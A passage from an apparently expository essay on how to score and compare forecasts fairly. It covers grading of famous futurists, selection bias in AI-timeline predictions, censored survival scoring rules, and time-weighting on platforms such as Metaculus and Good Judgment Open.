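The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Those outcomes averaged about 2.1, and most of that came from the random part. The perfect forecaster could predict only about a third of that 2.1, so its forecasts averaged 0.7 and missed by about 1.4. The extremist's forecasts for the same cases averaged 3.2, which was closer.

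This creates an incentive to exaggerate, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains. If people check forecasts only after crashes, a forecaster who believes a crash has a 5% chance does better by saying 95%. If the crash happens, saying 5% earns a Brier score of 0.90 and saying 95% earns 0.0025, where lower is better. If there is no crash, nobody checks, so the exaggeration is not penalized. The Brier score normally rewards forecasters for stating what they believe, but not when the outcome determines which forecasts are scored. Judging AI forecasters only on the milestones that AI has reached is the same mistake, because the best scores will go to whoever gave the highest probabilities to everything.

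Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened, for example by looking at every occasion on which someone warned of a crash. People who care mostly about extreme events can also use a weighted score, such as a weighted CRPS that counts errors about high values more heavily than errors about ordinary ones. They have to set the weights in advance and apply them to every forecast, including those about quiet years.

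### Grading famous futurists

Scholars and bloggers have graded several well-known futurists. They had to choose whose predictions to check, which statements counted as predictions, and how close a prediction had to be to count as correct.

One of the most complete tests covers *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% had an average rating of 2 or better, which he counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers, and the worst included human hibernation.

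Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates in their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to happen. He points out that they called a second list of 25 innovations less likely, with odds from 5 to 1 against to 5 to 1 in favour. Their confidence in the first list should therefore have been above 83%. If they gave every item 92.5% and 45% came true, their Brier score would be 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. That would be extreme overconfidence, but it doesn't show that their guesses were poor, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same items.

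Grades for the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil vary enormously:

| Grader | Predictions | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 made since the 1990s | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| Volunteers, 2013 | 172 made in 1999 about 2009 | True or weakly true, leaving out undecided cases | About half |
| Volunteers, 2020 | 105 made in 1999 about 2019 | "True" was the most common grade | 13% |
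| Volunteers, 2020 | The same 105 | Average grade close to "true" | 3% |
| Luu | 59 from a Wikipedia list | Correct as written | 7% |

Part of the variation comes from using different predictions. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who organised both volunteer projects, used predictions made in the same year, but those about 2009 did much better than those about 2019. The rest comes from how graders combine their verdicts. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu on the forum LessWrong, recounted the 2020 grades and found that 3, 6, 8 or 14 of the 105 predictions were true, depending on the method. The most common grade for a prediction about cochlear implants was "true", but many graders called it false, probably because they disagreed about what "very effective" and "widely used" meant.

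Kurzweil got his 86% by scoring himself under the most generous rule in the table. Luu adds that his correct predictions tended to be safe ones, such as that there would be no giant economic collapse. His bold predictions came true less often than his safe ones. If they had come true as often, even a low total would be impressive.

### "Fine" or poor?

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid choosing people who were famous for being right. He asked Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. People remember them for their stories, and Arb looked only at their non-fiction. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI might make this the most important century in history, so he had an interest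 in showing that long-range forecasts deserve attention.

Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the authors' non-fiction, and searched them for predictions about technology. Its scorers marked each one as right, wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky left the ambiguous cases and near misses out of his hit rates, and the last column counts them as failures.

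| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if the third group failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The rule for scoring in-between predictions matters most in the smallest groups. Among difficult predictions about what technology could do by a definite date, Asimov had 5 right, 1 wrong and 4 in between, so his hit rate is 83% if the in-between predictions are excluded and 50% if they count as misses.

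Karnofsky judged Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, and concluded that together they did about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people making a casual attempt. Luu was much harsher about futurists in general. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. The other futurists' predictions were too vague, too few or too distant to give a percentage.

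Some of the disagreement is about grading. Luu counts a near miss as a miss, and he refuses to grade a statement that something "may well" happen, although Arb marked one of these "unambiguously right". Arb also counted as right some statements that were a series of questions or a remark that an existing trend would continue. Luu's rule is stricter and mostly more sensible, but it removes cautious statements from the sample and leaves the confident ones, which are more likely to be wrong.

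Luu concedes that the Big Three would still score well above his futurists after stricter grading. The remaining gap probably comes from who is in each sample. Asimov and Clarke became famous for their fiction, whereas the people on Wikipedia's list became famous partly for making striking predictions, which is the kind of selection that Denrell and Fang warn about. Luu's low percentages are also based on only three people. For comparison, he chose some accurate forecasters from memory, which he admits could favour people who happened to be right. One of them, the programmer Steve Yegge, got about half of his nine predictions right on a strict reading, but most of them were for only five to ten years ahead.

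Karnofsky and Luu also judge track records by different standards. Karnofsky asks whether people can make interesting predictions that are fairly often right, so a 45% hit rate on hard questions impresses him. Luu asks whether the world turned out as the futurists described it. Neither has a baseline to compare the futurists against. Arb's scorers rated difficulty from 1 ("already generally known") to 5 ("prescient"), but they did so decades later, when it is hard to forget which ideas worked. Heinlein got only 1 of 17 difficult predictions right, not counting one ambiguous case, but we can't tell how bad that is without knowing how often other people's difficult predictions came true.

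Even the number of predictions found in a text depends on the reader. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave one Asimov article to an AI model, OpenAI's o1, and asked it to find and score the predictions about technology. Arb had found 14 and the model found 15, but only 10 matched, and only 7 of those received the same score. Repeated runs of o1 found between 12 and 17 predictions, and runs of an older model, GPT-4o, found between 6 and 17.

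### Published predictions about AI

Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions as a group were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Both groups most often predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

AI Impacts, a research project, described two biases in published predictions of when AI will arrive. People who expect AI soon are more likely to go into AI research, and they are also more likely to publish a date. AI Impacts estimated that the first bias could make typical predictions decades too early, and the second less than a decade too early.

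A simple example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose students' guesses about when human-level AI will arrive are spread evenly between 10 and 90 years from now, so the median is 50 years. Students who expect it within 30 years are four times as likely as the others to become AI researchers. The median among researchers is then 27.5 years. If researchers who expect it within 20 years are also twice as likely to publish their guesses, the median published prediction is 22.5 years. The published median is less than half the students' median, even though nobody in the example knows more than anyone else.

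Neither bias shows that the early dates are wrong, since some people enter a field because they understand its prospects better than outsiders do. But agreement on an early date among 50 researchers is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 50 people chosen at random from those with the same knowledge. Surveys reduce the publication bias by asking people who would never have published a date, though people still decide whether to reply.

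### Drawing questions by a fixed rule

Several of these problems shrink if somebody chooses the questions by a fixed rule before anyone knows the answers, and keeps all of them in the record. One such rule could be to ask, for every statistic in an annual report, whether it will rise by a given year.

People who test AI models often do the reverse and choose questions whose answers are already known. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer was already known for a test in 2025, it must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier test could be answered this way, and at least 10% in another. Writing questions from old news reports causes a similar problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. In one such set of yes/no questions, even weak prediction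 programs got more than 80% right.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the time of the test. A fixed rule for selecting questions still leaves out subjects that are hard to measure, and whoever writes the rule still chooses the subject. Rules that draw on regularly published data also tend to produce questions that are trivial or depend on one another.

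### Adjusting scores for difficulty

When forecasters answer different questions, their scores can be adjusted for question difficulty. ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting by AI models and people, estimates each question's difficulty from the scores of those who answered it. Sempere made a simpler adjustment to the Metaculus and PredictionBook forecasts by subtracting each question's average score.

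Suppose Ann answers questions 1 and 2, and Ben answers questions 2 and 3. Lower scores are better.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.10 |
| Ben | – | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Ann's average is better, but Ben did better by 0.06 on the only question they both answered. A model that gives each person a skill level and each question a difficulty level therefore rates Ben as 0.06 better and question 3 as much harder than question 1. Prophet Arena's *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* describes item response theory, a related method developed for school exams that also estimates ability together with features of each question.

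The comparison between Ann and Ben depends entirely on one shared question, so a little luck there could reverse the result. The method also assumes that a question is equally hard for everyone. If Ann is an energy expert who answers only energy questions, other people's scores make those questions look hard, and she gets credit for skill she may not have in other fields. The method cannot help with Kahn and Wiener because it needs several people's forecasts on the same questions.

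### Writing questions automatically

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents with web access to turn 2,500 texts, mostly news articles and notes on company revenue, into 14,073 forecasting questions. Other agents checked whether each question was worth asking, clear and possible to resolve. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,499 questions were left, about one in nine.

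AI agents wrote the questions in late September and early October 2025, with answers due between mid-October and the end of December. Agents also looked up the answers, resolving 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and cancelling 5. An expert checked 100 randomly chosen verdicts and disagreed with 4. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions were too flawed to resolve, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

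The set also separated stronger forecasters from weaker ones. Always forecasting the base rate of 29% would have given a Brier score of 0.207. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 (a skill score of 35%), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149 (28%) and Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179 (13%).

Generating questions automatically largely removes the forecaster's freedom to choose them and makes large sets easy to produce. But the news articles still determine the subjects. Commercial space launches and their regulation made up 4% of the questions, and the other eleven topics were mostly politics, economics, law and weather. The filters also remove questions whose answers would be difficult to look up, including many about what a technology can do. Every question resolved within about three months. The system could write questions about 2036 today, but nobody could score them for ten years.

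Changing whose forecasts people remember requires choosing the forecasters before the results are in, not just asking better questions. A researcher could ask every presenter at a conference the same questions and report on all of them, including those who turned out to be wrong. People who refuse to take part would still be missing, and those who know their forecasts will be checked may forecast more cautiously than they would in a book or an interview.

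## Forecast dates that have not yet been reached

Even if a researcher chooses the questions and the forecasters in advance, the answers come in at different times. For questions of the form "When will X happen?", the first answers all come from cases where X happened soon. The other questions are censored, meaning that X hasn't happened yet and we know only that its date is later than today. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, offers several ways to score forecasts without waiting for the last answer.

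### One hundred milestones

Suppose forecasters predict dates for 100 technical milestones, each with a constant hazard rate of 5% a year. The average wait is 20 years, and the chance that a milestone has not been reached after t years is e^(−t/20). That chance is 78% after five years, so about 22 milestones have been reached. Those 22 took 2.4 years on average.

The average wait of 2.4 years mostly reflects when it was measured, since milestones that arrive within the first five years cannot have taken longer than that. The average rises slowly. After 20 years, 63 milestones have arrived and the average is 8.4 years. After 40 years, 86 have arrived and the average is 13.7 years, which is still about a third too short.

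A forecaster who predicted 20 years for every milestone was right about the average wait. After five years, though, that forecaster looks far too cautious, because the 22 milestones reached by then came an average of 17.6 years earlier than predicted. A forecaster who predicted 2.4 years for every milestone missed those 22 by only about 1.2 years on average, despite expecting progress to be eight times as fast as it is.

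Claims with deadlines produce the opposite bias. "X by 2020" can fail in 2020, but "X by 2060" can't fail until 2060. The table shows the results after five years if people make the same claim about all 100 milestones.

| Claim about every milestone | True so far | False so far | Still open | True in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 10 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Within 4 years | 18 | 82 | 0 | 18 |
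| Within 10 years | 22 | 0 | 78 | 39 |
| Within 40 years | 22 | 0 | 78 | 86 |

The ten-year and 40-year claims both have perfect records at this point, although 61 of the ten-year claims will eventually fail. Forecasts with early dates fail first, so a critic who collects failed predictions will find mostly those. Anyone who looks only at the milestones reached will conclude that forecasters were too cautious. Both mistakes are possible with any list of forecasts that is only partly resolved, including the milestones that AI researchers dated in a 2016 survey.

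### Counting the unfinished questions

A fair score has to include the 78 unfinished milestones as well. Suppose three forecasters each assume a constant hazard rate for every milestone, which produces an exponential distribution of waiting times, with average waits of 20, 5 and 2.4 years respectively. If the average wait is m years, the probability of waiting longer than t years is e^(−t/m), and the probability density at t, in probability per year, is (1/m) × e^(−t/m).

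For a milestone that arrived, the log score uses the forecast's density at the time of arrival. For an unfinished milestone, it uses the probability the forecaster gave to a later date. If f is the forecast's density and F(t) is its probability of arrival by time t, the censored log score is:

- ln f(t) for a milestone that arrived at time t
- ln(1 − F(today)) for a milestone that has not arrived

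Under the log score, where higher is better, an exponential forecast with a mean of m years scores −ln m − t/m for each milestone reached after t years and −5/m for each one still unreached after 5 years. The 22 milestones reached took a combined 52.8 years, and the 78 others have been open for a combined 390 years, so the total score is −22 ln m − 442.8/m.

| Forecast | 22 arrivals | 78 unfinished | Total |
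|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait 20 years (correct) | −68.5 | −19.5 | −88.0 |
| Average wait 5 years | −46.0 | −78.0 | −124.0 |
| Average wait 2.4 years | −41.3 | −162.5 | −203.8 |
| Correct, but squeezed into five years | −35.4 | −∞ | −∞ |

Scoring only the milestones that have arrived ranks the three forecasters in exactly the wrong order, and including the unfinished milestones corrects the ranking. With both included, the total score is highest when the mean wait m is 442.8/22 = 20.1 years, the total time spent waiting divided by the number of arrivals. The same calculation on the arrivals alone gives 52.8/22 = 2.4 years, which is why the 2.4-year forecaster scored so well on them.

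The last row shows how a forecaster can exploit a scorer who looks only at arrivals. Lerch and colleagues explain that when scorers keep only outcomes in a certain range, a forecaster does best by putting all the probability in that range. Someone who believes in the 20-year average should therefore claim that everything will arrive within five years, while keeping their real relative probabilities for the dates in that period. That claim beats all three forecasters on the arrivals. But it gives 0% to a wait of more than five years, which happened 78 times, so its censored score is minus infinity.

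The total adds densities to probabilities, and a density depends on the unit of time. Switching from years to months lowers every forecaster's total by 22 × ln 12, so the gaps between forecasters stay the same. The total therefore means little except in comparison with another forecaster's total on the same questions.

### When the censored log score is proper

Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that the censored log score is proper, meaning that it rewards honest forecasts. The proof assumes that, given what the forecaster already knows, when observation stops carries no information about when the event would have happened. A scoring date chosen in advance meets that condition.

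Their proof splits the expected penalty for a wrong forecast into two parts, neither of which can be negative. One part is for misstating the chance of arrival by today, and the other is for misplacing the dates of the events that do arrive. In the example, the five-year forecaster trails the correct one by about 36 points, and about 35 of them come from putting the chance of arrival within five years at 63% when it was 22%. At this early stage, the score depends mostly on how many milestones each forecaster expected by now and very little on which years they expected them in.

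Forecasts given in intervals are hard to score partway through an interval. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to the years 2020–2029 and 60% to later, and the event hasn't happened by the start of 2025. The probability the forecaster gave to dates after that point could be anything from 60% to 100%, depending on how they would have spread the 40%. An even spread gives 80%. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, showed that the proof by Rindt and colleagues relies on an unstated assumption that removes this problem. Scoring at the boundary between two intervals avoids the problem, and narrow intervals keep it small.

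### Questions that opened at different times

All 100 milestones in the example started on the same day, but forecasting sites open new questions constantly. Suppose a second batch of 100 milestones, with the same hazard rate, opened three years after the first. Scorers have now followed the first batch for five years and the second for two. They want to know how well people forecast whether a milestone will arrive within four years, which has a true probability of 18%.

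In the first batch of 100 milestones, 18 arrived within four years. In the second batch of 100, about 10 have arrived and the other 90 are undecided. If the scorers drop the undecided ones, they have 28 arrivals among 110 milestones, or 25%. A forecaster who said 25% would then get a better Brier score than one who correctly said 18%. Dropping undecided milestones makes milestones seem to arrive faster than they do, because the second batch can add arrivals but no failures.

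In 1999 Graf and colleagues, working in medical statistics, proposed a reweighted Brier score to correct this. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) gives the intuition: observers usually see an early event, but often stop watching before a late one, so the late ones they do see should count for more. Let G(t) be the share of questions that scorers have followed for at least t years, and let p be the forecast probability of arrival within h years. Each question contributes:

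- (1 − p)² / G(t) if the event arrived at time t, within h years
- p² / G(h) if scorers know that it did not arrive within h years
- 0 if it is undecided

Scorers then divide the sum by the total number of questions. In the example, they have followed every milestone for two years but only half of them for longer, so outcomes settled after year two count double. The 19 arrivals in the first two years of either batch each count once. The 9 later arrivals count as about 17, and the 82 milestones that took more than four years count as 164. That makes 36 arrivals out of 200, or the correct 18%.

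The weights are correct only if the length of follow-up is unrelated to the features that forecasters use. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, found a case where this condition seems to have failed. They predicted when customers of the music service KKBox would cancel, using data that ended on 29 January 2017. One of their models ignored customers whose outcome was unknown, which exaggerates cancellations. At long horizons it still got a better reweighted score than a model that handled those customers correctly.

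Their simpler alternative is to score each horizon using only the cases that started long enough ago for the outcome to be known either way. In the example, that means scoring four-year forecasts on the first batch alone, which gives 18 arrivals out of 100. On this score, the model that ignored unfinished customers came out worse, as it should.

Scorers need to know when observation ends for every case, including settled ones. This is easy for forecasting questions, because the opening date and today's date are both known. Newer questions may also cover different subjects from older ones, which makes it hard to justify a single set of weights for all of them. Kvamme and Borgan's method therefore seems the better choice for forecasting sites, though it discards the ten early arrivals in the second batch.

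Some milestones may never happen, and Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, warn that both the censored log score and the reweighted Brier score can then favour the wrong forecast. Suppose the true chance that an event has not arrived by some date is 78%, and that in 10% of cases neither the event nor the end of observation ever comes. Under their formula for the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast is (0.78 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 76%, because those 10% of cases drop out of the calculation. Forecasting records can avoid this problem if the scorer picks a fixed day and counts every open question as "not yet", which keeps those cases in.

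### CRPS counted only up to today

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible date, but when a technology has not yet arrived, scorers know the outcome only for dates up to today. The obvious solution is to stop adding at today's date for every question, whether or not the technology has arrived.

Rindt and colleagues showed that *Survival-CRPS*, a similar-looking method, isn't proper, although *Countdown Regression* (2018), which introduced it, described it as proper. The method adds up penalties only until today for events that haven't happened, but continues past today for events that have. Placing probability after today rather than on today therefore worsens a forecaster's score if the event has happened and doesn't improve it if the event hasn't. If observation of every event ends on the same day, the best strategy is to claim that the event is certain to happen by then.

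The table applies three versions of the CRPS to the 100 milestones. The totals are in years, and lower is better.

| Forecast | Arrivals only | Survival-CRPS | CRPS up to year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait 20 years (correct) | 175 | 182 | 49 |
| Average wait 5 years | 30 | 95 | 88 |
| Average wait 2.4 years | 20 | 174 | 174 |

Survival-CRPS ranks the correct forecaster last. Of that forecaster's 182-year score, 133 years come from probability placed after year 5 on milestones that had already arrived. Scoring every milestone only up to year 5 restores the correct ranking.

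Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, derive this score and the censored log score from the same rule, which cuts the forecast off at today's date, just as the data are cut off. All the probability that a forecaster placed after today becomes a single outcome, "not yet", and the ordinary score then applies. They also tested methods that fill in the missing dates from the forecaster's own distribution, so that a forecast is scored partly against itself. In some of their simulations, these methods ranked a wrong forecast above the true one.

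How to score a single-date forecast depends on what the date means. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* proves that no scoring method can fairly judge forecasts of the average wait while some waits are unfinished, because the average depends on how long the longest waits last. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening, can still be scored fairly. Scorers replace any forecast or outcome date later than today with today's date, then measure the gap between the two. The three forecasters' medians are 13.9, 3.5 and 1.7 years, and their total errors after five years are 57, 152 and 290 years. However, any median later than year 5 would also have scored 57.

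### What the scores can't test yet

None of these scores measure the accuracy of a forecast for dates after today. Suppose three people all agree with the correct forecast for the first five years and give 78% to "later". One expects the remaining milestones to keep arriving at the same rate, another expects them all in year six, and the third thinks they will never arrive. All three have a censored log score of −88.0. The estimate of a 20.1-year average wait has the same weakness, because it assumes that the hazard rate will stay constant, and five years of data contain no information about whether it will.

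The ranking of imperfect forecasters can also change as the cut-off moves. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* simulated the failure of 10,000 products with an average life of six months. One forecaster had limited information about each product and used it correctly. Another had more information but greatly overestimated how long the products had left. Up to month 6, the overoptimistic forecaster had the better (lower) average CRPS, 0.380 against 0.440. Up to month 12, it had the worse one, 0.943 against 0.920. Both rankings are right for the period they cover, so an early lead may not last even if nobody changes a forecast.

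### Withdrawn and reworded questions

All these methods assume that observation ends for reasons unrelated to when the event would have happened. Moderators can break that assumption by withdrawing questions. Suppose that after one year they correctly judge that 39 of the 100 milestones are making no progress and withdraw them. By year five, 22 milestones have been reached and 39 are still open. If scorers drop the withdrawn questions from the record, the estimated average wait falls from 20.1 years to 11.3. If they instead treat those questions as unfinished after one year, the estimate is 13.0 years, still far too short. The censored log score would then favour someone who expected a 13-year wait over the correct forecaster.

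Reweighting doesn't solve this. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) notes that the usual method of estimating the weights becomes biased when the end of observation depends on the timing of the event.

Rewording a question can have the opposite effect. If moderators tighten the criteria whenever a new system comes close to meeting them, the question stays open after the event people originally forecast has happened, and those who expected it early look wrong.

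Scorers can reduce the damage by keeping withdrawn questions in the record and judging them by their original wording. Where that isn't possible, they can calculate the scores twice, first as if each withdrawn event had happened on the day of withdrawal and then as if it still hadn't happened today. If the same forecaster wins both times, the withdrawals don't affect the ranking. In the example, the withdrawals do affect it. The estimated average wait is 4.7 years under the first assumption and 20.1 under the second, so the five-year forecaster wins the first time and the 20-year forecaster the second.

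## How the scoring method treats time

A scorer has to choose which forecasts to count, even when an event has happened and nobody disputes the date. People change their forecasts while a question is open, so one question can produce many scores. In March 2023, Metaculus' community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.092 at the moment questions resolved and 0.126 over the whole time they were open.

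### Time-weighted averages

Most forecasting sites score each forecast for as long as it stands and average the results:

- time-weighted score = (days at first forecast × its score + days at second forecast × its score + …) / total days

Suppose a question asks whether something will be true in ten years, and the answer turns out to be yes. A forecaster who says 30% for nine years and 95% in the tenth has a Brier score of (9 × 0.49 + 1 × 0.0025) / 10 = 0.44. If only the days with a standing forecast count, a forecaster who joins in the tenth year and says 95% scores 0.0025, even though both gave the same forecast that year. The first forecaster's average horizon was five years and the second's was six months, so their scores measure different abilities.

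### Late entry and coverage

Forecasting sites have several ways to stop people from gaining by joining late. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a Baseline score, a rescaled log score that gives 0 for answering 50% and 100 for being certain and right. A person scores 0 for every day before their first forecast. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a score that compares each person with the crowd. For each day, the site takes the person's score and subtracts the median score of everyone with a standing forecast. It then averages these differences and multiplies the result by the share of days on which the person had a forecast.

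The table applies these rules to the ten-year question and adds a third person, who said 60% for nine years. It assumes that the median forecaster said 30% for nine years and then 95%. Good Judgment Open's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so they are twice as large as those used elsewhere.

| Forecaster | Brier score, active days only (lower is better) | Metaculus Baseline (higher is better) | Good Judgment Open, against the crowd (lower is better) |
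|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for nine years, then 95% | 0.44 | −57 | 0 |
| 60% for nine years, then 95% | 0.14 | +33 | −0.59 |
| Joins in year ten with 95% | 0.0025 | +9 | 0 |

Both sites' rules rank the person who said 60% first, whereas the plain average ranks the late entrant first. The Baseline score still treats time without a forecast as a 50% forecast, which gives people a reason to join early on questions where 50% is a bad forecast.

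Metaculus also ranks people by their Peer scores, which compare their log scores with those of others on the same questions. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the site adds up a person's Peer scores and divides by their total coverage, where coverage is the share of a question's lifetime during which they had a standing forecast. It treats any total coverage below 30 as 30, so someone who forecasts only one question and scores 300 points by luck gets an average of only 10.

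Before 2024, Metaculus ignored coverage and averaged the scores directly. Its design notes from that time give the example of someone who averages +20 on 40 questions, joins another halfway through and does equally well on it. The question they joined late counts as only +10, so the plain average falls to 19.8 although their accuracy hasn't changed. Dividing by coverage keeps the average at 20.

The scoring method is fair to people who join late, but it doesn't test long-range forecasting. Someone who answers hundreds of questions, always joining in the last tenth of a question's lifetime, can reach the top of the rankings without ever making a long-range forecast.

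### Questions that end early

Time-weighting can also reward dishonest forecasts if a question ends as soon as the event happens. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) give an example in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, where a question has a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks and a 90% chance of resolving no after a year. The forecast from the first two weeks makes up the whole score if the question resolves yes, but only 2/52 of the score if it resolves no. A forecaster who says p for two weeks and 0% afterwards expects a Brier score of 0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p². Lower Brier scores are better, and this one is lowest when p is 74%, though the true chance is 10%. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in the rule that Good Judgment Open and related sites used.

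Metaculus avoids this flaw by dividing the total score by the question's planned lifetime and giving everyone 0 for the days between an early answer and the planned end. Every day then has the same weight no matter when the question is answered, and honest forecasts do best. The drawback is that someone who correctly predicts an early event gets a small score, which confuses users enough that the site's FAQ has an entry on it. *FutureSim* (2026), a test of AI agents, also gives 0 for days before the first forecast, but it divides by the number of days until the answer, so it would have the same flaw on any question that can end early.

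Impatience can distort forecasts even if the scoring rule is proper. Metaculus awards reputation points when a question resolves, so on a question with a deadline, a correct "yes" can earn points soon, but a correct "no" earns them only at the end. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, worked out the best forecast for someone who prefers points sooner. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening soon, and a forecaster values points now 50% more than points at the deadline. Under the Brier score, their best forecast is (0.30 + 0.20 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 36%.

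Hoga and Lehmann then compared 775 Metaculus questions that had fixed answer dates with 798 that could resolve yes early. When forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the first kind of question and 17.1% on the second. The gap remained when they balanced the topics and compared each person's forecasts on the two kinds. They attribute the gap to impatience, but people may also overrate the chance of change in any topic, as Dillon suspected on PredictionBook. Questions that can resolve yes early usually ask whether something will change, so that tendency would also produce the gap.

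### Counting forward and counting back

Analysts often count time back from the day the question resolved, as Dillon did, instead of forward from the day of the forecast. When the event itself ends the question, forecasters can't know how much time is left until it resolves.

Counting back from resolution distorts calibration much as sorting questions by how long they took to resolve did. On questions like the earlier ten-year one with a 10% hazard rate, a forecaster who updates correctly every January goes from 65% in the first year to 10% in the last. If an analyst looks only at the forecast made in January of the year each question resolved, every forecast above 10% came true, and the forecaster looks far too cautious. An analyst who used all the forecasts made in a given January would find perfect calibration.

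Counting back from the date a question is answered sorts forecasts by outcome, which Lerch and colleagues advise against, but it does no harm when that date is fixed. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) grouped 353 million trades on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket by the time left until a contract closed. On Kalshi, prices were well calibrated in the last hour but too close to 50% when more than a month remained. Traders knew how much time was left in elections, whose dates are fixed, but not in contracts that close as soon as something happens.

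*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) avoids part of this problem by spacing its test dates between each question's opening and its planned close, because spacing them by the actual answer date would leak information about the answer. But it drops dates after an early answer and averages the rest. If a question has five test dates and the event happens between the first and second, the first forecast makes up the whole score instead of a fifth of it. Sempere and Lawsen described this flaw, which favours a model whose forecasts start too high.

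### The limits of a date question

A date question usually has a range, such as 2025 to 2065. To compare questions with different ranges, scorers can divide the CRPS by the length of the range, which gives a score between 0 and 1. Metaculus did this in an analysis of 88 numerical and date questions about AI, and compared the scores with those of a uniform guess, which spreads the probability evenly over the range.

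Suppose an event happens in 2030 and a forecaster was certain it would happen in 2040. The forecaster missed by ten years whatever the range, but the comparison depends on it:

| Range | Forecaster's CRPS | Uniform guess's CRPS | Forecaster's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2065 | 10/40 = 0.25 | 0.22 | −12% |
| 2025–2125 | 10/100 = 0.10 | 0.29 | +65% |

For an event a fraction x of the way through the range, the uniform guess scores (x³ + (1 − x)³) / 3. Lengthening the range worsens the uniform guess's score by moving most of its probability to dates long after 2030. It improves the forecaster's score only because the scorer divides the same ten-year error by a larger number. The forecaster beats the uniform guess only if the range ends after about 2068. A question writer who picks a late end date therefore makes everyone look more skilled.

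When the event falls outside the question's range, Metaculus scores the forecast as a yes/no question about whether the answer would be beyond the limit. Two forecasters who gave the same probability to "later" get the same score, even if one was off by one year and the other by 50.

### Small chances over long periods

Small differences in yearly probabilities add up over decades. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each year. One forecaster estimates this chance at 1% and another at 0.1%. Over 50 years, those rates imply a 39% chance and a 5% chance. The table shows each forecaster's expected score.

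| Score | Says 1% a year (correct) | Says 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, one-year question (lower is better) | 0.00990 | 0.00998 |
| Log, one-year question (higher is better) | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| Brier, 50-year question (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Log, 50-year question (higher is better) | −0.67 | −1.22 |
| CRPS over 50 years, in years (lower is better) | 7.8 | 10.1 |

On one-year questions, the second forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten, but their Brier score is less than 1% worse. Their log score is 25% worse. Over 50 years, all three rules show a clear difference. The CRPS shows it less strongly than the 50-year Brier score because the CRPS also counts the early years, when both forecasters gave the event little chance of having happened.

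Metaculus uses the log score because it wants to forecast rare, consequential events, but under this score one surprise can dominate a forecaster's record. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it doesn't. The site also doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1% or above 99.9%, so a forecaster who thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance this year can't enter that probability.

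### Errors in years and errors in ratio

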